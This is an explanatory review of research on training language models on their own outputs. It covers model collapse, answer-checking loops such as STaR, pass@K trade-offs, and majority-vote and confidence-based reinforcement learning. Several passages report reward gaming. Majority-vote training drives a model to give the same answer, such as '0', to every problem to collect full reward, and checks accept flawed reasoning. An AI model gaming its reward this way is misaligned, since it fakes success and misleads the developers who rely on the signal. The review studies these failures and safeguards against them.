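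The tests also magnify the difference. Suppose a program has 100 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 99.2% of the time will write a correct program 45% of the time. If that 99.2% falls to 97%, only 5% of its programs will be correct. Not every wrong token ruins a real program, but a small loss of reliability can still ruin most long answers. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rate the right option above the others, so the same loss may barely lower its score. This would explain why OLMo-2's scores held up while its writing got worse, and why Sumit and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B kept nearly all its multiple-choice accuracy after five rounds.

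Repeated training on a small dataset and the demand for exact answers are the most likely main causes, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed.

### More connectives, fewer questions

Benchmark scores also miss changes in how a model writes. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) repeatedly trained five small models on their own texts, using 3,000 texts per round and no human data. Each round continued from the previous round's weights. By the tenth round, GPT-2 used connectives such as "however" and "moreover" 126% more often and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more often. Its use of question marks fell by 92% and of passive constructions by 56%.

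Common measures of complexity rose at the same time. Words got longer, and so did the chains of grammatical links within sentences. A reader could easily mistake this text for more careful writing, although nothing in the loop had made it more accurate.

Liu proposes that features which require more nested grammar die out faster. Across the five models, this grammatical depth had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decline, compared with 0.23 for a feature's initial frequency. In models trained on human text instead, the correlation with depth was close to zero. But some of the depth labels are debatable. Irregular past tenses such as "went" count as deeper than regular ones such as "walked", even though both have the same grammatical function. The pattern also has large exceptions. Exclamation marks, which count as shallow, almost vanished from GPT-2's text, while parentheses became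 about eight times as common in one of the other models.

Part of the rise in variety may come from the sampling settings, which penalised words already used in a text. That would help explain why Liu found more varied words within short passages, while Srivastava's GPT-2, sampled without truncation at temperature 1, lost a quarter of its vocabulary over a longer sample.

### How much human data keeps a loop stable

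In June 2026, the press reported that tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse (e.g. Caswell, 2026, *The internet is full of AI slop*). The claim matches *Lost in Retraining* (2025), a mathematical study which found that a single data point from outside may be enough. The study covers exponential families, simple statistical models such as the bell curve and the coin toss, and doesn't test language models.

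A coin shows what such a result can and can't promise. Suppose a model learns how often a fair coin lands heads. In each round it generates a large number of tosses, and the developer adds h real ones and fits the model to the mixture. As Borkar's proof implies, any steady supply of real tosses keeps the model from settling on only heads or only tails, but its estimate still wanders around 50%, with a standard deviation of roughly

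0.5 / √(2h + 1)

With one real toss per round, the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and every estimate from 0 to 100% is about equally likely. One toss per round is enough to prevent permanent collapse in this example, but the model's estimate of the coin is still useless. With a hundred real tosses per round, the standard deviation falls to 3.5 points.

The coin model samples exactly from its own probabilities, so its errors are random. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) studies models that sample at other temperatures. Sampling this way pushes a model in the same direction every round. At low temperatures the models collapse onto their most probable outputs, and at high temperatures they also lose the information in the original data. The paper proves that this can happen even when each round includes a limited amount of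 outside data.

The two results are compatible, because a little human data can stop a model from getting stuck by chance without stopping a steady push. Suppose people give answer A to a question 60% of the time and answer B otherwise. The model starts from the same 60%, samples at temperature 0.8 and learns the mixture of human and model answers exactly. Its share of A answers then settles at these levels:

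| Human share of each round's data | Long-run share of A answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 97% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 63% |

Taori and Hashimoto's bound on feedback likewise gets tighter as the human share grows. The amount of human data a loop needs therefore depends on how strongly its sampling and training distort the data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share of synthetic data varies with the task. For image models, it finds that training is more stable when the first model already approximates human data closely and every round includes a meaningful share of real images.

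Song and colleagues tested adding a small share of fresh, verified programs to the training data. In one comparison, a code model kept 36% of its original score after five rounds without a filter and 25% with the so-called execution filter. It kept only 18% when verified programs made up 5% of each round's data. Correct programs are unlikely to have made the model worse, so the drop from 25% to 18% may be chance, but the result gives no sign that 5% was enough.

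Developers can also change how a model learns from its own text. Models tend to be more confident about text they generated than about unfamiliar text, so the training method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores every token to which the model already gives a probability above a chosen threshold. This stops training from reinforcing the model's most confident predictions. According to Sumit and colleagues, models trained this way could use 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. With a threshold of 90%, training would skip a token with a predicted probability of 97% and include one with a predicted probability of 60%, whether or not either token is correct.

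## Keeping only answers that pass an exact check

A developer who has the right answers to a set of questions, or a program that can test answers, can discard every wrong answer a model writes. The false-positive rate is then zero, so by simple arithmetic one round of filtering would leave no errors. Real training loops gain much less, because a check can only select from the answers the model produces, and it usually covers the final answer but not the reasoning behind it.

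### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a language model on reasoning it had written itself, using known answers as the check. They had thousands of questions with answers but only about ten examples of written-out reasoning. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-J reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes its reasoning and a final answer.
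2. A program compares the final answer with the known one and discards the response if they differ.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on the responses that remain.
4. The fine-tuned model answers the questions in the next round.

These are reset rounds, which the researchers chose to avoid overfitting. The loop ended when accuracy stopped rising.

A question that the model never gets right adds nothing to the data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave GPT-J a second attempt at each question it had missed, with the right answer as a hint. If GPT-J then wrote reasoning that ended in that answer, they added the reasoning to the data without the hint.

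| Test | GPT-J with worked examples | Fine-tuned on answers only | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J's best score from any round nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-J more than tripled its score but still failed nine problems in ten. Only 29% of the training problems had yielded a usable solution, and checking answers could not produce solutions for the rest.

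The model also has to be good enough to begin with. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right at first and 32% after one round with hints. The older and smaller GPT-2 couldn't improve this way even on arithmetic.

### How much a check improves the data

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a check contributes before any training takes place:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

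The generator is f, and g is the model that checks its answers. J(f) is the average score of the generator's answers, such as the share that are correct. The checker gives each answer a score û_g, and the function w turns that score into a weight. f[w(û_g)] is the generator's output reweighted this way. A plain filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0.

In the earlier example of a model that is right 70% of the time, the filter that let through half of the wrong answers raised accuracy to 82%, a gap of 12 points. A filter that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero. An exact check would reach the maximum gap of 30 points, provided the model got each question right at least occasionally. When a model checks its own answers, f and g are the same, and the gap is called the model's generation-verification gap.

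Song and colleagues measured this gap on GSM8K for base models from several families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. The table gives results for the Qwen-1.5 models when they scored answers from 1 to 10 and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
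| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible, because a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. The researchers report that the relative gap rises steadily with the computation used for pretraining. In this table it rises overall but dips at 7 billion parameters, and the plain gap shows no clear trend above 4 billion.

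They also conclude that small models can't improve themselves in this way, but whether they can depends on the method. Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained less than a point from scoring its answers out of ten. It gained 3 to 5 points when the researchers instead kept the answers it gave the highest probability of being "Correct".

On some tasks, filtering a model's answers by its own judgment made almost no difference at any model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, and filtering changed that by less than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so having it check its own answers adds little.

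Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, yet on 4-by-4 puzzles only the largest models would have clearly benefited from checking their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and its own check would have raised this to 25.8%. The 7-billion version's check would have made its results slightly worse. A task that is easy to verify in principle may therefore still need an external check, and for Sudoku a few lines of code could have checked every grid perfectly.

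The researchers then trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers that passed the models' own checks, and repeated the process. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On harder competition problems this took about four rounds. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap could account for.

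### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

A program can check a sum or a sudoku grid, but it can't work out who discovered a disease, so a developer needs a trusted source for facts like that. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied whether models can recognise facts that they can't yet produce. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to state each fact and to judge whether a right or a wrong version of it was true.

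The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When they changed the answers in the training sentences, the models gave the new answer when asked directly, but many accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

The gap also appeared in deployed models. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it were equally good at rejecting its own wrong answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share that were correct from about 50% to about 87%.

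That condition probably explains most of the difference from the near-zero gap on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas the Qwen models had to judge mistakes they had just made and presumably found plausible. In the 2026 experiments, the gap also depended on the type of fact. It was widest for facts that a model had seen often enough to recognise but too rarely to recall, and it mostly closed for familiar ones.

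Training a model on facts it has checked itself could go wrong if a developer reuses text that a model wrote before a fact changed. Results from Davidson and colleagues suggest that the updated model may still accept the outdated answer, though they didn't test whether this kind of training improves a model.

### String programs and an exact interpreter

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) ran a version of the STaR loop on a task where exact checking takes almost no compute. A compressed copy of Qwen3-4B, small enough for a single consumer graphics card, wrote short programs that transform text. The model saw two input-output examples, and its program also had to work on further inputs.

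Suppose the examples turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace" and "Alan Turing" into "Turing". A program that returns the last word fits both examples, and so does one that returns everything after the first space. They give different results for "John von Neumann", so at least one must be wrong.

Strozzi made the tasks by running random programs on names, dates, email addresses and codes, which produced the right outputs. An interpreter then ran the model's programs and checked whether their outputs matched the right ones exactly. Only the model's programs that also worked on the unseen examples were added to the next round's training data. The random programs used to make the tasks were never added, and no larger model was used. The starting model already had some training on tasks of this kind with up to three operations, but none on its own programs.

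Progress was measured on two sets of 200 tasks, an easy set with up to three operations per task and a hard set with up to four. The score was pass@8, the share of tasks for which at least one of eight sampled programs was right. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| | Easy, round 1 | Easy, round 2 | Hard, round 1 | Hard, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | +6.4 | +2.3 | +3.2 | +3.9 |
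| Average of four training runs | +7.2 | +1.9 | +5.1 | +2.8 |

Averaged over four runs, the second gain is smaller than the first on both sets, so the averages don't support the idea that each improvement helps produce a larger one. The first run might have meant this, because its gain on hard tasks grew slightly from one round to the next. Strozzi writes that every run slowed down, but on the split used to compare runs, the first run solved 76, then 84, then 92 of the hard tasks, an equal gain each time. Either that run isn't among the four or the statement is slightly too strong.

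### Why the base model wins with more attempts

Strozzi also gave the base model and the model from round 2 of the first run 64 attempts at each task:

| | Easy, pass@8 | Easy, pass@64 | Hard, pass@8 | Hard, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the base model with eight attempts, but with 64 the base model was ahead on both sets in all four runs, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200.

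A calculation shows how such a crossover can arise. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance per attempt on each of two problems, and training raises this to 30% on the first and lowers it to 0.1% on the second.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@64 |
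|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| Trained model | 15% | 48% | 53% |

The trained model is three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it has almost lost the ability to solve a problem that the base model could solve given many attempts.

Strozzi concludes that training only made the model more likely to produce programs that the base model could already write. The loop has little means of doing more because, as with sharpening, training can reinforce a right answer only if it appears among the samples. The totals fit this conclusion, but they don't rule out that the trained model also solved a few tasks that the base model missed in all 64 attempts.

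An exact check therefore keeps wrong answers out of the data but doesn't necessarily protect rare right ones. Song and colleagues got a different result with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model judged its own answers, it solved fewer problems over many attempts as the rounds went on. This decline disappeared when they used the true GSM8K answers instead. They attribute the decline to the model settling on wrong answers that its own check had accepted.

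That can't explain Strozzi's result, because the interpreter rejected the wrong programs. The number of samples may matter. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will get at least one right answer in eight samples only 34% of the time, but it will almost always get one in 128 samples, the number in Song and colleagues' standard set-up. With few samples, many problems that the model could solve are left out of the training data. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so the number of samples is only a possible explanation.

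### Can training reach beyond the base model?

Strozzi's experiment used one small model, one miniature programming language and two rounds of self-training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found the same crossover on a larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched a known solution or passed unit tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

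In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sharpening explained only part of the drop. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, which fits the idea that solvable problems drop out of training when too few answers are sampled.

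One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass a set of unit tests, so guessing is unlikely to explain it.

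They also argue that the base models could already write the solutions that the trained models produced. To support this, they measured the probability that one base model assigned to such solutions, but they used only two problems. They have much broader evidence that the range of solvable problems shrank.

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, provides the opposing evidence. According to Strozzi, it found that training improved pass@K at both small and large K and solved problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. Some of these problems were graph-colouring puzzles larger than any in the training data. The training ran for thousands of steps on varied tasks, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. The researchers periodically reset that copy.

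The penalty alone probably doesn't explain the difference. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. Longer training and more varied tasks are more likely reasons, although the studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

Strozzi objects that a model may score zero only because it had too few attempts. In the string-program experiment, some types of task appeared impossible for the starting model when the test contained three to five of them. With more tasks, it solved 5% to 38% of the same types. Repeated attempts at a single problem can mislead in the same way, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. This weakens any claim based on a few failures, but it doesn't explain an improvement across the whole range of K.

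In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where the gain from reinforcement learning comes from. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to get the same improvement from the base model without training it.

Sharpening, which favours whole responses that the base model already assigns high probability, did no better on AIME than choosing the most probable token at each step. But the method used was approximate and left 22% of responses without a final answer, so ideal sharpening might do better.

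A combination of the two models came much closer. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models disagreed on the most probable next token, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the full gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. Also inserting the base model's own most probable token at later disagreements raised it to only 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the tokens the trained model had learned to choose.

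With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The trained model had therefore lost some solutions that the combination could still find when the base model wrote most of the text. These results support Yue and colleagues' claim about the loss of range, but they also show that reinforcement learning did more than sharpen the base model. They leave open whether the base model could have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

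When training is short and covers a narrow set of problems, the evidence mostly suggests that a check brings out abilities the base model already had. ProRL suggests that longer training on a broader set of problems can add new ones. All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the crossover doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to the leading models.

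### Errors that pass the check

A check on final answers can reject every wrong answer and still accept bad reasoning. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home. GPT-J chose the right option, a tree, but its stated reason was that "Squirrels are not small dogs." The STaR check accepted responses like this because it covered only the chosen option.

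How often this happens depends on how easy it is to guess the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and gets all of those right, but guesses at random on the other 60%.

| Type of question | Chance that a guess is right | Unsound share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 1% | 1% |
| Five options | 20% | 23% |
| Two options | 50% | 43% |

The check still improves the reasoning in the data, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often. But on questions with two options, nearly half of the accepted responses are guesses. Zelikman and colleagues describe such questions as a weakness of their method and leave filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

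If the model copied the proportions in its data, further rounds would gradually remove the lucky guesses. But they would not remove a faulty shortcut that gives the right answer every time on the training questions, because the check accepts it as often as sound reasoning. The hints in STaR have a similar weakness, because once GPT-J has been given the answer, it can reach it by almost any argument, and a match is no longer good evidence of sound reasoning. Training on these responses still raised the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5%, so many of them must have been useful.

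Faulty reasoning that passes the check can do damage in later rounds. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to get right answers to more questions, but this also produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsensical and the model stopped improving. Chandra and colleagues found that thoroughly flawed solutions did similar harm.

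Tests of programs can also be too weak. With 64 attempts, Strozzi's base model wrote a program that fit the two visible examples for 79.0% of the easy tasks, but it wrote one that also worked on the unseen examples for only 68.0%. So for 11% of the easy tasks, every program that passed the visible test was wrong. A loop that checked only those two examples would have trained on such programs as if they were correct. Strozzi's loop avoided this by testing programs on more examples, but most software accepts far more inputs than any set of tests can cover.

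Finally, the answer key can be wrong or arbitrary. Another CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, but the key accepts only the train station. In one of the experiments with hints, GPT-J wrote that people wait for flights at airports and then chose the train station. An exact check against this key rejects the airport, which is a sensible answer, and accepts GPT-J's response even though it contradicts itself.

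## Rewarding the answer the model gives most often

A developer who can't check answers exactly can ask the model each question many times and treat its most frequent answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a reinforcement-learning method on such pseudo-labels and called it Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Each step has four parts:

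1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems.
2. A program reads off the final answers and finds the most frequent one for each problem.
3. Every solution that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
4. The researchers update the model once on these rewards, and the updated model writes the next solutions.

If 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in 12, those 20 get the reward whether or not 12 is right. The model changes at every step, so the pseudo-label for a problem can change too.

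### When the vote is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. In 15 samples, the right answer wins if it appears at least eight times, which happens 79% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 21% of the time. More samples make both results more extreme:

| Model is right | Vote of 15 is right | Vote of 101 is right |
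|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind Self-Instruct, prove a general version for questions with two answers. If the model is right with probability 50% + γ, a vote of m samples is wrong with a probability of at most

exp(−2mγ²)

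If the model is right with probability 50% − γ, the same bound, exp(−2nγ²) for n samples, limits the probability that the vote is right. The bound is loose. With 101 samples from a model that is right 60% of the time, it allows the vote an error rate of 13%, while the true rate is about 2%. But it shows that extra samples only reduce random sampling error and can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

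Rewarding the most common answer can raise or lower average accuracy, depending on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of another 30. Its average accuracy is 54%. A majority vote over 15 answers is right on about 61% of the questions, and a model trained until it always gives its most common answer would get 70%. With 30 questions of the first kind and 70 of the second, these figures are 46%, 39% and 30%.

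Most mathematics problems have many possible answers, which makes voting safer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win.

### Early gains and a collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested SRT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained on extra mathematical text. They trained it separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, a collection of competition problems; 919 from past AIME competitions; and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set taken mainly from a website for competition training. For comparison, they also trained the model on the true answers. They averaged its accuracy on three held-out tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American competition.

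At its best, SRT roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with each training set. On MATH and the old AIME problems, it essentially matched the best results from training on true answers. But the votes may not have supplied all the useful information. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones.

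On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the run with true answers kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 problems by then, so the decline began during its first pass through the data. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The reward favours this behaviour because a model that answers "0" to everything makes every vote unanimous and gets the full reward on every problem without solving any of them.

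As accuracy on the held-out tests began to fall, the reward jumped, because the model's answers to the same question now almost always matched. The divergence from the base model, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved, jumped too. A developer can track both measurements without knowing the correct answers. Because they changed at about the same time as accuracy, a developer in this run could have used them as a signal to go back to an earlier copy of the model, but not to predict the collapse.

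### Why a model settles on one answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states a mathematical result for a single question. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true. This is the limit of sharpening. In practice, chance can also decide the outcome. In the example above, a vote of 15 picks the model's less likely answer 21% of the time, and training then makes that answer more likely.

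If training only made the model always give the answer it already gave most often to each question, it would end up about as accurate as a vote among the base model's samples. Shafayat and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 itself, without using the answers. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time it was asked. Its accuracy levelled off without collapsing, slightly above that of a vote among the base model's answers.

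The collapse on DAPO was worse because the model came to give one answer to every problem, including those it had been getting right. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains the difference. With 30 problems, every vote soon becomes unanimous, so all the solutions to a problem get the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. With thousands of problems, the model keeps reaching ones on which its solutions disagree, and it can remove all these disagreements at once by giving every problem the same answer.

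### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked on 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, for which they used the true answers. Accuracy on the held-out tests peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the gain. This remedy requires some true answers, and it doesn't help the model improve past the peak.

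The second remedy was to label each problem once, with the base model's most common answer, and keep those labels throughout training. This made training much more stable and gave results comparable to SRT's. Many of the fixed labels must have been wrong, but a model that answers "0" to everything now gets a reward only on problems labeled 0. Updating the labels during training therefore seems to have improved the results little, while allowing the model to collapse.

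For the third, the researchers trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by how often the base model was right, which requires true answers, or by how often it gave its most common answer, which doesn't. The model trained on this subset three times over without collapsing and became about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. The three passes take about 1,090 steps, well past the point where training on the full set had collapsed. Easier problems probably help because the votes on them are right more often. A model also has less to gain from a stock answer when its answers already agree on the right one.

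### How much depends on the base model

Rahman and colleagues tested majority voting on Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 problems in mathematics or science. The only model that improved was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the model that Shafayat and colleagues used. It improved in both subjects. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, made temporary gains in science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

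The choice of problems made this a demanding test. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a model had solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts, and they spread these evenly across difficulty levels. On roughly half of the problems, the right answer must have had less than half of the votes from the start.

Wrong labels alone don't explain the failures. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and didn't update these labels during training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama's results got worse at 50%. As with the fixed votes on DAPO, training on many wrong labels did less damage when the labels stayed the same as the model changed.

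Rahman and colleagues argue that success depends on whether a model's written reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. They used a language model to judge this. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers were much less likely than Qwen's to follow from the written reasoning. Voting on final answers doesn't distinguish answers supported by the reasoning from unsupported ones.

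To test the idea, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Rewarding the majority answer then improved the model's results on held-out tests, but not when the second stage contained only the final solutions. Training on the reasoning without the 52 billion tokens gave modest gains. Both stages used text from outside the model, so Llama could learn from its own votes only after learning a good deal from other sources.

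A specialised base model isn't immune either, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the model that collapsed on DAPO.

### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

A developer can also skip the vote and reward a model for being sure of itself. Yang and colleagues describe a method called Intuitor, whose reward is known as self-certainty. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and then averages this over the response:

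self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(uniform ‖ model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With only two possible tokens, the value would be 0 for a 50–50 split, 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1. It keeps growing as the less likely token's probability approaches zero. Unlike a majority-vote reward, which can't rise above 1, self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can always increase its reward by becoming more confident.

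In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, including those where majority voting worked. Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar results with RENT, a related method that rewards low entropy. They tested five models on six sets of questions. RENT collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations, and plain majority voting collapsed in three. None of the collapses involved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which again suggests that the base model matters. But RENT lowered that model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 73.2% to 64.8%.

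Confidence is probably a weaker signal than a vote because a model can assign high probability to every word in a bad solution. A vote at least requires separately sampled solutions to reach the same result. Yang and colleagues also report that rewarding low entropy can eventually make a model overconfident and cause it to omit the words that connect its reasoning.

### Right answers that disappear

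Wang and colleagues trained their models on the test questions, without the answers. This method is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), and most work on safeguards uses it. The scores measure how well a model does on questions it has trained on, which is a weaker result than improvement on new ones.

Average scores can also hide a loss of accuracy on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three models' answers to each question during training. It classed 44.5% of the questions as answered correctly throughout, 21.6% as "degraded", meaning that the model could solve them at first but became less accurate, and only 0.7% as newly learned.

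The ratio of about 31 to 1 makes voting look worse than it is, because a question counts as learned only if the model goes from failing it to solving it. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues classed 53.8% of questions as degraded, yet overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If every degraded question had ended up wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, so many of them must have lost only part of their accuracy. The degraded share was much smaller in stronger models, at 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

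On the MATH-500 questions that Llama eventually got wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. Lin and colleagues also tracked the flip rate, the share of questions whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. Right answers made up 41.1% of Llama's samples while the flip rate was high but only 3.3% once it had fallen, and they rarely recovered after that.

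A developer can calculate the flip rate without knowing the correct answers, so Lin and colleagues propose it as an early warning. But the rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer.

### Safeguards against a wrong majority

A narrow win is more likely to be an accident than a clear one, so some methods are more cautious when the vote is close. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO does the opposite. If a share f of the answers agrees with the winner, each of them counts for

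√((1 − f)/f)

Each answer that matches the most common one has a normalized advantage of 1.73 when a quarter of the answers agree and 0.58 when three quarters do. The total push towards the most common answer, summed over the group, is the same in both cases.

Their method, SCRL, rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 answers, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. If no answer qualifies, SCRL rewards none, but it still penalises answers that are both rare and written with above-average uncertainty. This relies on wrong answers often being easier to spot than the right one.

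The PC-Dr.DPO method of Wang and colleagues trains on preference pairs that favor the most common answer over the others, and it tends to make smaller updates when the majority is weak. It also saves a model's solutions the first time they all agree on an answer. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the saved solutions. Removing this step lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. However, the saved answer could be wrong, and the model would then train on it even if the later vote were correct.

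TTRL-Guard, a method from Lin and colleagues, adjusts training on each question according to how the model's most common answer has changed. While that answer keeps changing, the method reduces its reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a disputed question has settled, the method often skips further training on that question. On Llama, TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded questions from 60.2% to 28.0%.

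The table shows average accuracy over the tests in each study. The PC-Dr.DPO rows leave out two models on which some runs collapsed.

| Safeguard | Model | Before training | Plain voting | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-3B | 23.6 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 41.6 | 49.3 |
| TTRL-Guard | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
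| TTRL-Guard | Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
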